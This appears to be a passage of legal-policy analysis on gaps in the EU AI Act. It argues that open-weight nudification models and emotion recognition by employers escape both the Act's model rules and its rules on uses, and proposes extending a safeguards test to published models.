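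The EU AI Act's rules on uses and models leave a gap when a mid-sized developer publishes the weights of a photo-editing model under an open-source licence. Training the model took far less than 10²⁵ operations, so the duties on systemic risk do not apply. The weights alone may not count as an AI system, in which case neither Article 5 nor its safeguards test applies to the developer. Even if the model counts as general-purpose, the few duties an open-source developer still has, such as adopting a copyright policy, would not stop anyone from using the model to make a nudification site.

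A less obvious gap is in the kinds of misuse each set of rules covers. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that the Act itself pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the Code demands extensive measures against it. But those measures concern systemic risks, so a large developer may spend months testing whether its model could help someone build a weapon, yet have almost no legal duty concerning an employer who uses the same model to score employees' tempers. These priorities are reasonable for the developer, but they mean the model rules do not make up for weak enforcement of Article 5.

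For nudification, lawmakers could close most of the gap by applying the new safeguards test to published models as well as to systems. Wang and colleagues' three conditions seem to hold: rules on uses are hard to apply because the operators hide; the harm is severe and comes directly from the technology; and lawful users would lose little. A developer could comply mainly by leaving explicit images out of the training data, and would not be liable for operators whose retraining amounts to a significant technical modification.

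No equivalent fix exists for emotion recognition. A speech model has to detect anger to translate or subtitle an argument well, and a developer can't leave angry voices out of the training data without making the model worse at these lawful tasks. Lawmakers who want to protect call-centre employees from emotion recognition therefore have to regulate what employers and integrators do.
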